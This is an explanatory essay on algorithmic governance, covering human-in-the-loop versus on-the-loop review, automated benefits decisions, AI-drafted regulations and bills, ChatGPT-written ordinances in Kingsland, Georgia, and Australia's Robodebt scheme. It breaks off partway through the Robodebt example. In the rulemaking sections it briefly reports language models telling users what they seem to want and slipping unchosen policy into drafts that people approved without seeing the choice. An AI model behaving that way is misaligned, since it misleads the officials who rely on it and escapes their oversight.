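# Algorithmic and Human Governance: Can Institutions Keep People in Control of Rules and Decisions?

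## What separates machine-assisted from human-assisted governance?

Algorithmic governance is the use of software to make, apply or enforce the rules by which public bodies and regulated firms treat people. Tax agencies, benefits offices and traffic authorities have relied on it for decades. Older programs apply fixed rules to facts that someone enters. Newer ones use machine learning to derive a scoring formula from past cases, or language models, which can draft a decision letter or a regulation. The institution usually assigns a person to review the result, but that person's role varies widely.

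In machine-assisted human governance, people make the rule or decision and are accountable for it, while software supplies drafts, evidence or advice. In human-assisted machine governance, the software's output takes effect unless someone stops it, and people provide its inputs, monitor it, correct it or formally approve its output. Which arrangement lasts and which is better are separate questions, and answering either requires a clear distinction between the two.

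An invented benefits office will serve as the example. It receives 100,000 claims a year. Its software reads each application, compares it with tax and address records, and recommends payment or refusal. The recommendation is wrong in 5% of claims, or 5,000 a year, and the office's reviewers recognise 60% of the errors they examine. If they examined every claim, they would find 3,000 errors and miss 2,000. If they examined a random tenth of the claims, they would find 300 errors, and 4,700 would stand. (Both figures assume that reviewers never spoil a correct recommendation.)

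### Making a rule, applying it and hearing a challenge

Governing such an office involves making a general rule about who qualifies and for how much, applying the rule to each claim, and hearing claimants who think the result is wrong. Lawyers have long distinguished making rules from deciding cases. Danielle Keats Citron's *Technological Due Process* (2008) traces the American version of this distinction to two Supreme Court cases about taxes in Colorado. In 1908 the court held that property owners who faced a special tax because of their own circumstances had a right to be heard. In 1915 it held that people who faced an across-the-board tax had no such right, because it would be impractical to hear everyone affected by a general rule. Public participation in rulemaking later became the substitute for those hearings.

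An institution can automate any of the three tasks and leave the others to people. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes the Dutch system of speeding fines, in which the law fixes the amount, a camera and a computer apply it, and a prosecutor looks at the case only if the driver appeals. The benefits office could do the reverse, with caseworkers deciding the claims and software sorting the appeals and rejecting those that raise no new fact. Coglianese (2021) calls the automation of rules "robotic rulemaking" and the automation of cases "algorithmic adjudication".

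The boundary between making a rule and applying it is not always clear. Coglianese describes a possible system that would use medical records to determine whether a claimant meets a specified probability threshold for disability benefits. Someone has to choose that threshold. Suppose the benefits office pays every claimant whom the software scores at 0.8 or above, and 4,000 of the year's claims score between 0.7 and 0.8. A manager who lowers the threshold to 0.7 grants those 4,000 claims without reading any of them. The manager has made a general rule, even if the office classifies the change as a software setting.

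Citron makes the same point about translating a statute into code. Programming languages have a smaller vocabulary than human ones, programmers seldom know benefits law, and yes-or-no questions are easier to code than questions that require weighing several factors. US food stamp law, for instance, limits unemployed, childless adults to three months of help, with six exceptions that refer to further exceptions. A programmer may be tempted to code the three-month limit and leave out the exceptions. Between September 2004 and April 2007, programmers put more than 900 incorrect rules into Colorado's benefits system, which then produced hundreds of thousands of wrong decisions and calculations. One rule denied Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, to patients with breast or cervical cancer because of limits that were in neither federal nor state law.

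Citron accepts that many of these were mistakes, but argues that they had the effect of new policy on large numbers of people who never had a chance to comment on it. Her argument is more persuasive where the statute leaves a gap that a programmer has to fill, because a rule that contradicts the statute is unlawful whatever procedure produced it. The designers of the Dutch student grant system faced such a gap when they turned the provisions on travel expenses into an algorithm, and an administrative court later rejected their reading. The need to automate a rule can also shape it before anyone adopts it. Citron cites an account from Massachusetts, where information technology specialists talked officials out of benefits policies that would have been difficult and expensive to automate.

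A decision is harder to challenge when nobody can tell which task went wrong. Citron gives the example of a sixty-year-old woman in Colorado who loses her apartment, spends two weeks with her sister and then lives on the streets. Federal law counts her as homeless, which can increase her food stamps, but the system does not increase them. The caseworker may have misread the facts about the sister, or the code may contain a wrong rule about staying with relatives. The system also prompted caseworkers to enter whether a claimant was a "beggar", which no law or policy required, and the answer may have affected the result. Because the system kept no record of its steps, the woman cannot know whether to contest a fact or a rule. A person may still hear her appeal, but that person has little to examine and, in Citron's account, tends to presume that the computer was right.

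### The default and the cost of disagreeing

At each of these tasks, the arrangements differ in what happens if the human does nothing and in how much effort or risk the human takes on by disagreeing.

A reviewer in the benefits office is looking at one claim. The screen shows the claimant's details, the software's recommendation to refuse, and two buttons, "approve" and "change".

Under machine-assisted human governance, a claim that nobody opens stays undecided. If all the reviewers fell ill for a week, claims would pile up and people would wait for their money. The reviewer has the application, the records and enough time to read them. To press "change", the reviewer has to write a line of explanation, and the letter to the claimant carries the reviewer's name whether or not they press it.

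Under human-assisted machine governance, the reviewer sees the same screen, but the recommendation becomes the decision at midnight on the third day. Pressing "approve" only clears the claim from the reviewer's list. Pressing "change" opens a four-page form, requires a supervisor's signature and sets the reviewer back on a daily target. If all the reviewers were ill for a week, every letter would still go out on time, including about 96 that were wrong.

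A visitor who saw only the screen could not tell the two offices apart. A log showing that a named official had approved 98% of recommendations would not be enough to distinguish them either, because an approval rate that high can result from good software or from inattentive reviewers.

The default outcome alone cannot separate the two, because every process with a mandatory signature would then count as human governance. Suppose the second office abolishes the midnight deadline and requires a click on each claim, but keeps the form, the supervisor and the target. Inaction now stops the claim, but most reviewers will still click "approve", and the software's output will still settle nearly every case. The office still has human-assisted machine governance, with formal approval added. For people to be governing, the decision must wait for them, and disagreeing must be little more burdensome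 than agreeing. That burden is a matter of degree, so some offices will be borderline. It includes the effort of finding out that the recommendation is wrong, which can far exceed the effort of pressing a button. Legal tests of human involvement depend on similar facts about a reviewer's time, information and authority.

In practice, some systems have made it very hard for officials to disagree with them. In 2005, Florida's online benefits application had no option for a relative seeking help on a child's behalf, although state law allowed such claims. Citron reports that caseworkers could not overrule the omission, because the online form was the only way to apply. In Colorado, caseworkers entered fictitious data to get around the system's errors, and officials published 5,943 pages of workarounds. Tech Policy Press' *When Government Algorithms Quietly Become Rules* argues that, legally,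 a mandatory system that makes a permissible result harder for officials to reach may function as a binding rule.

### In, on and over the loop

Engineers and lawyers usually describe the reviewer's position in relation to a loop. With a human in the loop, no decision takes effect until a person has acted on it. With a human on the loop, decisions take effect automatically while a person monitors them and may intervene. "Human over the loop" has the least settled meaning, but it generally refers to someone who sets a system's operating limits and does not follow individual decisions.

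Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial image of the loop with a causal definition. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces decisions by default but the person can prevent, modify or override them. They compare the first role to a gate and the second to a switch. In the benefits office, a claim that nobody acts on waits under the first arrangement but goes out at midnight under the second. On a well-known scale of automation levels, a computer that acts if the human approves sits just one step below a computer that allows the human a limited time to veto, but Baum and Laux hold that the human's role changes in kind between those two steps.

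They also sort switches by when the person can act. A monitor may stop a decision before it takes effect. An auditor who reads last week's log can only change future decisions. Someone who sets constraints in advance and revises them in light of results shapes what the system may do without handling individual cases, which comes closest to being over the loop. If the office's software decides a batch of claims overnight, a reviewer who checks it before the letters go out can still stop each decision, however many hours have passed. The same official may be a gate for refusals and a switch for payments, so the classification also depends on the process.

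Baum and Laux's categories describe who can affect a decision and are not meant to measure the quality of oversight. A person who must click "approve" before each case can proceed, but does so without judgement, provides no oversight. A well-prepared monitor with real power to intervene may protect claimants better. Baum and Laux also define oversight as a corrective role outside the process, so a reviewer who both decides claims and oversees the software is partly checking a process they help to run. Where one person has to do both, Baum and Laux recommend an independent overseer at another level of the organisation.

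A system with a "human in the loop" is therefore not always machine-assisted human governance. The phrase covers reviewers who read the file as well as those who approve it without reading, and they can be told apart only by how hard it is for them to disagree with the machine. Calling a system human-assisted machine governance is also not a criticism. An office that pays claims automatically while a capable person monitors the system belongs in that category, and it might make fewer mistakes than an office where tired officials decide everything.

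### From street-level officials to system designers

Scholars noticed the shift well before machine learning reached government. In *Global Labor*, the sociologist Aneesh (2009) studied workers in India who worked online on projects for corporations in the United States. No manager could supervise them directly across continents, and he found that the software through which they worked held the work together. He called this "algocracy", which runs on programming, whereas a bureaucracy runs on legal and rational authority and a market runs on price. The philosopher John Danaher later used the word in an objection to the legitimacy of such systems.

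Bovens and Zouridis had already described a comparable change inside the Dutch state. They start with the street-level bureaucrat, a public employee who deals directly with citizens and has wide discretion over benefits or penalties. The officials who awarded Dutch student grants were street-level bureaucrats. They knew many of the students and sometimes telephoned to ask how they were doing. They could also be arbitrary. A girl might receive less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and a head of department who saw a student arrive by car concluded that the student could pay for university.

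The grants department began using computers in the mid-1960s, at first to store information and print decisions. Automating one step required standard inputs from the step before it, so officials lost discretion at progressively earlier steps. By the early 1980s officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they "merely pressed a button" to accept the computer's decision. A new law in 1986 specified the assessment in detail, and form-processing staff replaced the officials. The computer then decided every application, and a person assessed one only if the student objected. Around 1996 the agency began to phase out the form-processing staff too, as applicants entered their own data and the remaining staff turned to building and linking systems.

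Bovens and Zouridis call these stages street-level, screen-level and system-level bureaucracy.

| | Street-level | Screen-level | System-level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role of computers | Supportive | Leading | Decisive |
| Human involvement in single cases | Full | Partial | None |
| Key staff | Case managers | Production managers | Systems designers |
| Discretion under the law | Ample | Little | None for those who carry it out |

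Bovens and Zouridis see real gains in the last, system-level stage, because software decides without seeing details such as a student's car. They also cite research from 2000 which found that the legal quality of decisions rose strongly when expert systems supported them fully, and that most errors arose where the system gave incomplete support and officials relied on it too heavily. They suggest that the screen-level stage may therefore be the worst of the three constitutionally, although this is a tentative inference from one piece of research. They worry more that discretion has moved to the designers, who decide how to define vague terms and which databases to connect. In a later chapter, Zouridis, van Eck and Bovens (2020) extend the system-level label to organisations that use data science to direct their resources and interventions.

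### What would count as stability?

An arrangement is a stable equilibrium when nobody who can change it would gain by doing so, and when it returns to its original state after small disturbances. A marble can rest on top of an upturned bowl, but a slight push makes it roll off for good, whereas a marble inside a bowl rolls back.

The director, the legislature and the courts can change the benefits office, and so can the reviewers, who need nobody's permission. If a reviewer stops reading the files, those claims move from machine-assisted to human-assisted governance, and no document will record the change. Human control is therefore an equilibrium only if careful reading is worthwhile for both the reviewer and the director.

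The long life of an arrangement is weak evidence that it is stable. An office may keep human decisions for thirty years only because no software could do the work, so the arrangement was never tested. Human decisions that survive a surge in claims, a budget cut or a marked improvement in the software are stronger evidence, because each of these makes automation more attractive. Recovery after a lapse is also evidence, as when an office lets refusals go out unread during a backlog but resumes reading them once the backlog clears, rather than making the exemption permanent. It would be further evidence if similar offices began with different arrangements and ended with the same one. In each case the evidence has to concern practice, because a legal duty to sign can remain in force after reviewers have stopped checking what they sign. Useful measures include how long reviewers spend on a claim,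 how often they override the software, and how many deliberately planted errors they find.

The Dutch grants agency supplies a little evidence of this kind. Its officials accepted or rejected the computer's proposals for a time, but that arrangement did not last. Bovens and Zouridis argue that new systems increase the pressure to centralise an organisation, formalise its rules and standardise its work, and that those changes encourage further systems. In the 1990s, after the agency was automated, students complained in large numbers, employees disliked what had become conveyor-belt work, and the computer system performed poorly. Management reorganised the agency and introduced a new computer system, but did not bring back the officials who had once awarded the grants.

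That response fits a stable, machine-run arrangement, but the evidence comes from one agency, and Bovens and Zouridis limit their claim to large organisations that process routine cases under a legal framework. They think the change came more easily where the law had an if-then form and where managers who wanted efficiency backed the legal experts and system designers. They leave open whether teaching, nursing or policing would follow. They also report that there was never an explicit debate about whether the change was desirable. Politicians approved the regulations and investments one at a time, so it is hard to know whether those who could have reversed the change preferred the result or had never considered it as a whole.

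## Are machines already writing rules?

The Dutch grants agency used computers to apply rules that people had written. Language models can also write the rules, and officials have begun using them to do so. A chatbot wrote most of the text of several ordinances in one Georgia city. Legislative lawyers in Washington are fixing bills produced by similar tools, and the US Department of Transportation has used AI to draft at least one federal regulation. No machine can legally adopt these texts, and a council, legislature or agency head still has to approve them. Algorithmic and human governance therefore differ here in how much people decide before that approval.

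### How a US regulation is made

Congress passes a statute that gives an agency authority over a subject, such as pipeline safety, and leaves much of the detail to the agency. Staff study the problem, choose an approach, and draft the regulatory text and a preamble. The regulatory text will enter the Code of Federal Regulations and bind people. The preamble explains the choice and is often much longer. The White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reviews the important drafts. The agency then publishes a notice of proposed rulemaking and invites comments from anyone. Staff read the comments, revise the proposal where they see reason to, and publish a final rule with answers to the significant objections. People and firms that the rule harms can ask a federal court to strike it down.

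Agencies can now use software at every step of rulemaking before court review. *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (Ascher, 2026) lists tasks that might suit a language model: reviewing the literature, setting out competing views, testing a proposal for weak points, improving the prose and summarising comments. In all of these, the model works like a research assistant or junior lawyer and the agency's staff still write the rule, but some officials want the model to do much more.

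### Federal plans and an unpublished rule

ProPublica reported in January 2026, based on departmental records and interviews with six employees, that the Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with its own version of Gemini, Google's language model. More than 100 staff attended a demonstration in December 2025, where one of them recalled the presenter saying that Gemini could do 80% to 90% of the work of writing a regulation. He took a topic from the audience and typed in some keywords, and Gemini produced a document that looked like a notice of proposed rulemaking. One employee remembered that it seemed to lack the regulatory text, the only part that would be legally binding.

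At a meeting in January, the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes. He wanted rules to go from an idea to a complete draft, ready for White House review, in 30 days. Complex federal rules usually take months and sometimes years. According to the meeting notes, he needed only a "good enough" rule, not a perfect or even a very good one. At a conference the same month, Justin Ubert, a division chief at the department's transit agency, predicted that people would eventually fall back to monitoring "AI-to-AI interactions".

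Ubert's forecast describes human-assisted machine governance. The presenter's plan is harder to classify, because staff would still finish each draft, but one employee took it to mean that their job would be to proofread. The 80–90% figure doesn't settle the question, because it is a presenter's estimate reported second-hand, and it measures the share of the work rather than the share of the decisions. The part left to staff could include every important choice or none. The department had also lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the start of 2025, including more than 100 attorneys, so fewer people would be checking more text.

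The 30-day schedule was a target. The only product ProPublica could point to was a draft rule for the Federal Aviation Administration, which the department had written with AI but not yet published. Zerzan called the department the first agency fully equipped to draft rules with AI, but two senior technology officials elsewhere in the administration doubted it, and one of them thought the claim was largely marketing.

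Other federal projects aim to remove rules. In 2025, a leaked presentation from the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, proposed eliminating half of all federal regulations, with software drafting the documents for attorneys to edit. At the Department of Housing and Urban Development, a DOGE employee built a tool called SweetREX to look for provisions that the underlying statute does not require. Ascher notes that the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations for repeal and drafts the paperwork. Repeal goes through the same procedure as a new rule, and choosing which of thousands of provisions to drop is a policy decision, even if the software presents the choice as a search result.

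By September 2026 Bridget Dooling, who teaches administrative law at Ohio State University, considered the use of AI to write regulations "no longer hypothetical". In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity*, 2026), she writes that federal agencies are already doing this but do not acknowledge it in any specific rulemaking. Outsiders therefore cannot count the rules that AI helped to write, or tell how close the Department of Transportation has come to its 30-day goal.

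The United Arab Emirates has announced a broader plan. In April 2025 its cabinet approved an office whose AI system would connect the country's laws with court rulings and public services and regularly suggest amendments. The system would therefore identify laws that need to change, a task the American plans leave to officials. The government expected lawmaking to become up to 70% faster, but that figure, like Zerzan's, was a forecast.

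### Sorting public comments

Agencies have used software to sort public comments for years. Before that, contractors photocopied the comments, cut them up and sorted the pieces into categories, as Coglianese recalled at a panel covered in Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions*. He thinks software now does the sorting quickly and rather effectively.

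A summary of comments can still affect the rule, because staff will respond to the objections they see. At the same panel, which a left-leaning coalition sponsored, the civil rights lawyer Jonathan Walter warned that officials could tell a system to ignore every comment that mentions race or gender. As a precedent, he cited DOGE staff who in 2025 asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether projects with grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities counted as diversity programmes. He gave no example of an agency filtering comments this way.

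An honest mistake is more likely and harder to find. An agency must answer significant comments, and a court may strike down its rule if it misses one. To confirm that a summary omits nothing important, staff would have to read the whole record, which is the work the software was meant to save them. Ascher suggests two partial checks. An agency could run the software on comments from an old rulemaking and compare the results with what its staff found at the time. It could also have staff identify some significant comments on the new rule and check whether the summary includes them. If neither check is practicable, he doubts that the agency should use the software.

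Britain has tried a version of this with a tool called Consult, which sorts responses to government consultations into themes. The government reported in 2025 that Consult had sorted more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. If they spent no more time than that, they had less than two seconds per response, so they must have checked the themes or a sample. That is a sensible way to measure typical accuracy, but it is likely to miss a point raised in only one response.

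### Bills that reach Congress's lawyers

Members of the US House of Representatives send their ideas for bills to the Office of Legislative Counsel, whose lawyers put them into statutory language. After interviewing eight current and former officials, Politico reported in August 2026 that congressional staff and outside groups were increasingly sending in text from ChatGPT or Claude. One person who has advised congressional staff on the technology said that fixing such drafts takes the lawyers longer than writing them from scratch would, according to the extract in Townhall's *Congressional Lawyers Buried Under AI-Generated Legislation* (2026).

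The office had little time to spare. In the previous two-year Congress, 61 lawyers and 19 support staff prepared more than 30,000 drafts, according to The Insider, a Russian news site, citing the same report. That is nearly 500 drafts per lawyer, or about one every working day. In the first 60 days of the current Congress, the office received 5,623 requests, 72% more than two years earlier. AI may not have caused much of that rise, since the current Congress opened in January 2025, well before the complaints of August 2026. The head of the office, Warren Burke, told a House subcommittee that text from outside takes considerably longer to review and edit, whether a person or a computer wrote it. Lobbyists were sending in bad drafts long before chatbots existed, but chatbots let many more people produce long ones.

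Some of the errors are plain mistakes, such as citations to the wrong section of the US Code. Others involve choices the drafter did not notice. Wade Ballou, who ran the office until 2024, gave the example of public money that could be given as a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* mentions another, a definition of "state" that covers only the fifty states and so excludes the District of Columbia and tribal nations from a programme. Politico's sources also said that staff who let a chatbot write the bill no longer have to learn the subject as deeply.

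These drafts are not law. The Insider reports that neither chamber is known to have voted on a text written entirely by AI. The lawyers' office still has to turn most proposals into usable bills, so people check them first. Its delays could weaken that check, because members tired of waiting can introduce a generated bill directly.

### City ordinances that took effect

The first well-known case of an AI-written law comes from Porto Alegre, Brazil. In 2023 the councillor Ramiro Rosário asked ChatGPT for a proposal to stop the city from charging residents for stolen water meters. As Jeantet and Savarese (2023) report in *Brazilian city enacts an ordinance secretly written by a surprising new staffer*, he changed nothing in the text and did not tell his colleagues where it came from until they had passed it.

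Rosário was experimenting with one ordinance, but in Kingsland, Georgia, a city of about 20,000 people, the practice became routine. The reporter Steven Hsieh obtained the city manager's entire ChatGPT history, 1,974 sessions between November 2023 and September 2026, and described it in Transformer's *Rewrite this as a new ordinance* (2026). The manager, Lee Spell, often used ChatGPT for work that would otherwise have gone to a lawyer, a grant writer or a press officer. In December 2025 he heard talk of a data centre and found that the city had no standards for one. He gave ChatGPT a draft from DeKalb County, near Atlanta, told it to rewrite the text for Kingsland, and had a new draft in under a minute. The council passed the ordinance 3–0 in March 2026, after one member praised whoever had put it together.

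Parts of the ordinance did not fit Kingsland. Tom's Hardware's *Georgia city manager used ChatGPT to draft a data center ordinance*, which relays more of Hsieh's findings, reports that the ordinance referred to a Heavy Industrial district that does not exist in the city's code. It also let the city manager approve alternatives to the required cooling system, a power that in Kingsland normally belongs to the council or its planning commission. Nobody in the reported exchanges seems to have decided to give the manager that power.

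The ordinance failed for a different reason. A month after the vote, the head of a local river conservation group told Spell that the council had not held the public hearing that Georgia law requires before zoning decisions. Spell asked ChatGPT to reword his reply "without sound[ing] like we broke the law". He later said the city might not have needed a hearing, because the ordinance did not explicitly amend the zoning code. News4Jax's *Kingsland to reconsider data center rules* (2026) quotes a public notice from May in which the city conceded it might have skipped procedural steps. A week after the notice, the council rescinded the ordinance 4–0 and stopped accepting data centre applications for a year.

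The data centre ordinance drew attention because a developer wanted to rezone nearly 700 acres for an industrial park that could include data centres. Kingsland's other AI-written rules drew no such attention. In October 2025 Spell asked ChatGPT for an ordinance on backflow, which is used water running back into the public supply. ChatGPT ended its replies by offering a fuller version, a schedule of fees and a guide for staff, and Spell answered "yes" each time. The exchange took three minutes, according to El País' *El pueblo de EEUU al que gobierna ChatGPT*. Two weeks later the council approved the package almost word for word. The city's water superintendent had read the ordinance before the vote, but when Hsieh asked him about it, he did not recognise a $50 inspection fee. He also said that a $25 annual charge for each device was a mistake, because owners were supposed to pay it once.

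Spell maintains that every ordinance gets human review. The superintendent's reading supports him but also shows how little such a review can achieve. No ordinance in Kingsland became law until the manager submitted it and the council voted, but the councillors had little basis for disagreement. According to the AI Governance Institute's *ChatGPT Wrote Kingsland's Laws. No One Was Told* (2026), the city did not disclose the authorship before the votes and had no policy on AI. By the test of how hard it is to disagree, this looks like human-assisted machine governance with formal approval added.

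One city cannot show how common this is. Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments, and only Kingsland supplied a full history. Spell also used a free account, which restricts access to the most capable models, so he might have gotten fewer mistakes with a paid one. Records from Washington State suggest milder forms are widespread. Cascade PBS's *Everett officials, among others in WA, using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) describes thousands of pages of logs in which city staff asked ChatGPT for policy documents, feedback on policy and summaries of public comment. None of the records its reporters reviewed included a disclosure of AI use, although state guidance calls for one.

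### What a reviewer cannot see in a fluent draft

The superintendent read the fees and did not object. He may have been careless, but reviewing a finished text is also a different task from writing one.

Suppose the benefits office needs a rule on when to treat a claimant who is staying with relatives as homeless. A caseworker who starts from a blank page soon notices that she must choose how long a stay should count. She might call a shelter, look up how many claimants each answer would affect, or drop the time limit and ask whether the relatives are willing to let the claimant remain. A language model returns a paragraph with a limit of 14 days. The reviewer sees good grammar, a correct citation and a plausible number, but no sign that the limit could have been 30 days. If 2,000 of the year's 100,000 claimants have stayed with relatives for between 14 and 30 days, that paragraph settles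 all of their cases on this point. Later reviews of individual claims will not expose the choice, because the reviewers check each decision against the rule, and the decisions follow it correctly.

Readers can catch a wrong citation by looking it up, but they can't see from the text that an option was left out, and an unlabelled policy choice looks like ordinary drafting. Examples of such choices are the definition of "state" in the House drafts and a provision in Kingsland that keeps small homes at least 500 feet from existing single-family subdivisions. El País reports that Spell could not remember whether he or ChatGPT had set the distance. When Hsieh asked him for the reasoning behind part of a resolution that halted apartment building, Spell said he would have to ask GPT.

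People overlook options too. In 1981 the Transportation Department's highway safety agency repealed a rule that required airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars. It reasoned that manufacturers would install belts that passengers could detach, which would save few lives. The Supreme Court rejected the repeal in *State Farm* (1983), partly because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. A proofreader could have checked every sentence of the agency's explanation without noticing that gap. Human drafting therefore doesn't guarantee that every option is considered. Still, as Dooling says in a line Ascher quotes, "If you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking." Drafting gives someone a chance to notice a choice, and it leaves a person who can later explain it.

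He proposes a working rule that agencies should not use a model's output where checking it would take as much effort as doing the analysis themselves. A lawyer can check whether a draft interprets one court decision correctly, but checking that it is consistent with all relevant precedent means finding the precedents, which is the original task. If the account from Capitol Hill is right, many generated bills already fail this test.

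To reveal hidden choices, Ascher also suggests that staff ask a language model the same question several times and compare the answers, which vary partly by chance. If one draft says 14 days and the next says 30, the reviewer learns that there is a decision to make. Agreement between drafts is weaker evidence, since they may all repeat the usual answer in the model's training data. He would also show reviewers the prompts, because models tend to give users what they seem to want, and a model asked for reasons to repeal a rule will produce some. In Kingsland, a councillor who had seen the one-line prompt for the data centre ordinance might have asked who chose the numbers. Ascher presents this advice as provisional and reports no tests of whether it works.

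### The case for letting machines draft

Supporters point first to the shortage of staff and time. Spell said that ChatGPT freed him from grunt work and let him go out and manage construction projects. Without AI, a city that has no in-house lawyer may have no ordinance when a developer arrives, or may copy a neighbour's by hand and import the same ill-fitting clauses. Ascher, who is critical of the administration's plans, expects the next administration to face the same pressure, with much to do and fewer people.

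They also point out that officials have never written everything themselves. In Fulton County, Georgia, Commissioner Dana Barrett accused colleagues of submitting four AI-written resolutions, none of which the commission passed at that week's meeting. One of those colleagues, Marvin Arrington Jr., would neither confirm nor deny it. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* reports that he compared such tools to the staff, attorneys and templates that politicians already rely on, and said that technology "does not cast a vote". He is right that officials have long delegated drafting, but an official can ask a staff attorney why a draft contains a 500-foot limit, and the attorney can explain it.

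The time an agency saves by drafting rules with Gemini depends on whether its staff still read the drafts. Suppose that a careful reading of a proposed rule takes two working days, or 16 hours. At 20 minutes a draft, Gemini could produce 48 drafts in that time. The agency could publish at that rate only if staff stopped reading the drafts, and if they read them all, it saves only the hours they used to spend writing. Ubert said that many people see humans as a "choke point". Ascher wants the capacity for review to set the pace, arguing that oversight means little when staff receive more text than they can evaluate. The saving can still be large when writing was the slow part, as it may be for a long preamble on a decision that officials have already thought through.

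Consistency is a less certain benefit, because a general chatbot can answer the same question differently on two occasions. Narrower tools do better, such as the House's Comparative Print Suite, which shows how a proposal would change existing law. Engadget reports that the suite returns an error if it cannot work out where a change belongs. A chatbot would likely produce a confident sentence instead. The suite makes this kind of mistake visible, but staff still write the bill.

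Mike Horton, the Transportation Department's acting chief AI officer until August 2025, compared the department's plan to having a high-school intern write its rules and warned that people would get hurt. The comparison may underrate current models, but his point about the stakes does not depend on it. The department's rules keep aircraft in the air and stop gas pipelines from exploding, so a rare error in a rule can be worse than many errors in a letter.

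### Giving reasons, and contesting them in court

The Administrative Procedure Act of 1946 requires American agencies to state the basis and purpose of their rules, and it directs courts to set aside agency action that is "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under *State Farm*, an agency must examine the relevant data and give a satisfactory explanation that connects the facts it found to the choice it made. A court can reject a rule because the agency ignored an important part of the problem or offered an explanation that contradicts the evidence. Judges look at the reasons the agency gave when it acted and do not accept better ones its lawyers think of later.

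Lauren McFerran, who directs a technology institute at the trade union federation AFL-CIO, argued at the panel that AI could make rules harder to defend. Courts expect an agency to show how it got from the evidence to the decision, and nobody can fully trace an advanced model's steps. Her argument is persuasive when the model makes the choice, such as which regulations to repeal. It is weaker when officials choose and the model only writes up their reasons, because a court reviews the published explanation, not how it was written.

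The opposite danger is that AI-written rules become too easy to defend. A model can write a respectable preamble for a decision that officials made for other reasons or never really considered. A litigant who suspects this has to find out which rules AI helped to draft, and Dooling argues that they usually cannot. Agencies do not disclose this, and generated text can pass undetected. Courts also apply a presumption of regularity, under which they assume officials did their jobs properly unless a challenger produces clear evidence otherwise. They seldom let challengers question officials about how they reached a decision. Challengers therefore need evidence before they can look beyond the published record, but most of that evidence is not in the record.

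Dooling accepts that the public has never known who writes what in a regulation, since staff are anonymous and outside interests sometimes supply language. She thinks this was tolerable while people could reasonably assume that agencies controlled the writing, but contractors had already weakened that assumption, and AI "undermines it completely". She accepts that AI and other outside helpers have legitimate uses in rulemaking, but she thinks humans should make the policy decisions and doubts that current doctrine can ensure they do.

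A challenger can still win without knowing whether a person or a model wrote the preamble, because the rule is vulnerable if the preamble overlooks an obvious alternative or a significant comment. The gap that Dooling identifies matters most when the text would satisfy a judge even though no official did the reasoning, and better models will produce more such texts. Detection software offers little help. Barrett relied on it in Fulton County, and Arrington replied that Barrett had used AI to accuse others of using AI. The exchange did not settle who wrote the resolutions.

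Hsieh could reconstruct Kingsland's ordinances because Spell handed over his whole account. Some of the other governments refused, citing legal privilege. Many were still searching when Hsieh published, and a handful sent screenshots of a few chats.

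## How do automated case decisions work in practice?

An agency may apply a rule to thousands of people a week, and each official sees only a fraction of the results. Most cases pass through the same stages: intake, data matching, a score or rule, a queue, a reviewer, a notice and an appeal. What a person can change depends on the stage at which they see the case.

### One claim from intake to appeal

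A hotel cleaner might apply for benefits after two months without shifts. The online form has a box for her income over the past year but none for months without work. A clerk taking the claim by telephone could note the gap, but the software uses only the entries in the boxes.

The software then compares the cleaner's claim with tax records. She has entered the hotel's name, but her employer files its taxes under a company name, so the software counts one job as two. Robodebt, an Australian debt-recovery scheme, duplicated some people's earnings in this way. A person comparing the entries would probably notice that the amounts were identical. The software adds up the income, finds that it exceeds the limit and recommends refusal. Nobody assesses the cleaner's case at this stage, and the people who influenced the result wrote the rule months or years earlier.

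Her claim then enters a queue, where the selection criteria determine whether anyone reads it. Suppose the office sends 10,000 of its 100,000 claims to reviewers, and these include 2,000 of the 5,000 errors. Reviewers recognise 60% of those, or 1,200. They miss 800 and never see the other 3,000, so 3,800 wrong decisions go out. Even perfect reviewers could have prevented only the 800 they missed. Whoever sets the criteria for the queue may therefore have more influence over the total than the reviewers do. If the cleaner's claim is among the 10,000, a reviewer can still call the hotel and change the result, as long as the screen shows where the income figure came from and the daily target leaves time for a call.

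Once the notice goes out, the claimant usually has to start any correction. If the notice says only that her income is too high, she can't tell from it that the software counted one job twice, and she may not even learn that software was involved. IDM's *Agencies Fail Transparency Test on Decision Systems* describes an official review of 23 Australian agencies with legal authority to automate decisions, only four of which disclosed that they did so.

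An appeal can change the result, but few cases may get that far. Suppose half of the 3,800 wrong decisions are refusals, and one in ten of the refused claimants appeals and wins. The office would then correct 190 decisions and leave 3,610 wrong. The cleaner's appeal would also correct only her own case. The software will count the next hotel worker's job twice unless someone reports the cause to its maintainers. Claimants whom the office overpays have no reason to appeal, and they may learn of the mistake only when another program checks their records years later.

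### Robodebt

Robodebt was designed to find old overpayments of that kind. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services compared the income welfare recipients had declared with the income their employers had reported to the tax office. The department had already been matching these records for years. According to the Royal Commission's overview of the scheme, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), compliance officers used to investigate discrepancies by checking the file, contacting the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, asking the employer for details. They examined about 20,000 files a year, choosing those where an overpayment seemed most likely.

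Under Robodebt, the department asked recipients to explain the discrepancy online. If they did not reply, or confirmed the employer's total, software spread that total evenly over the period the employer had given, often a full year. Benefits depended on actual income in each fortnight, so the average could be badly wrong. Suppose a woman earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half a year, loses her job, and claims benefits for the other half, truthfully reporting no income. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the year. The software divides this by 26 and assigns her A$500 of income for every fortnight in which she claimed. If A$500 is enough to reduce her benefit, she receives a bill for money she does not owe.

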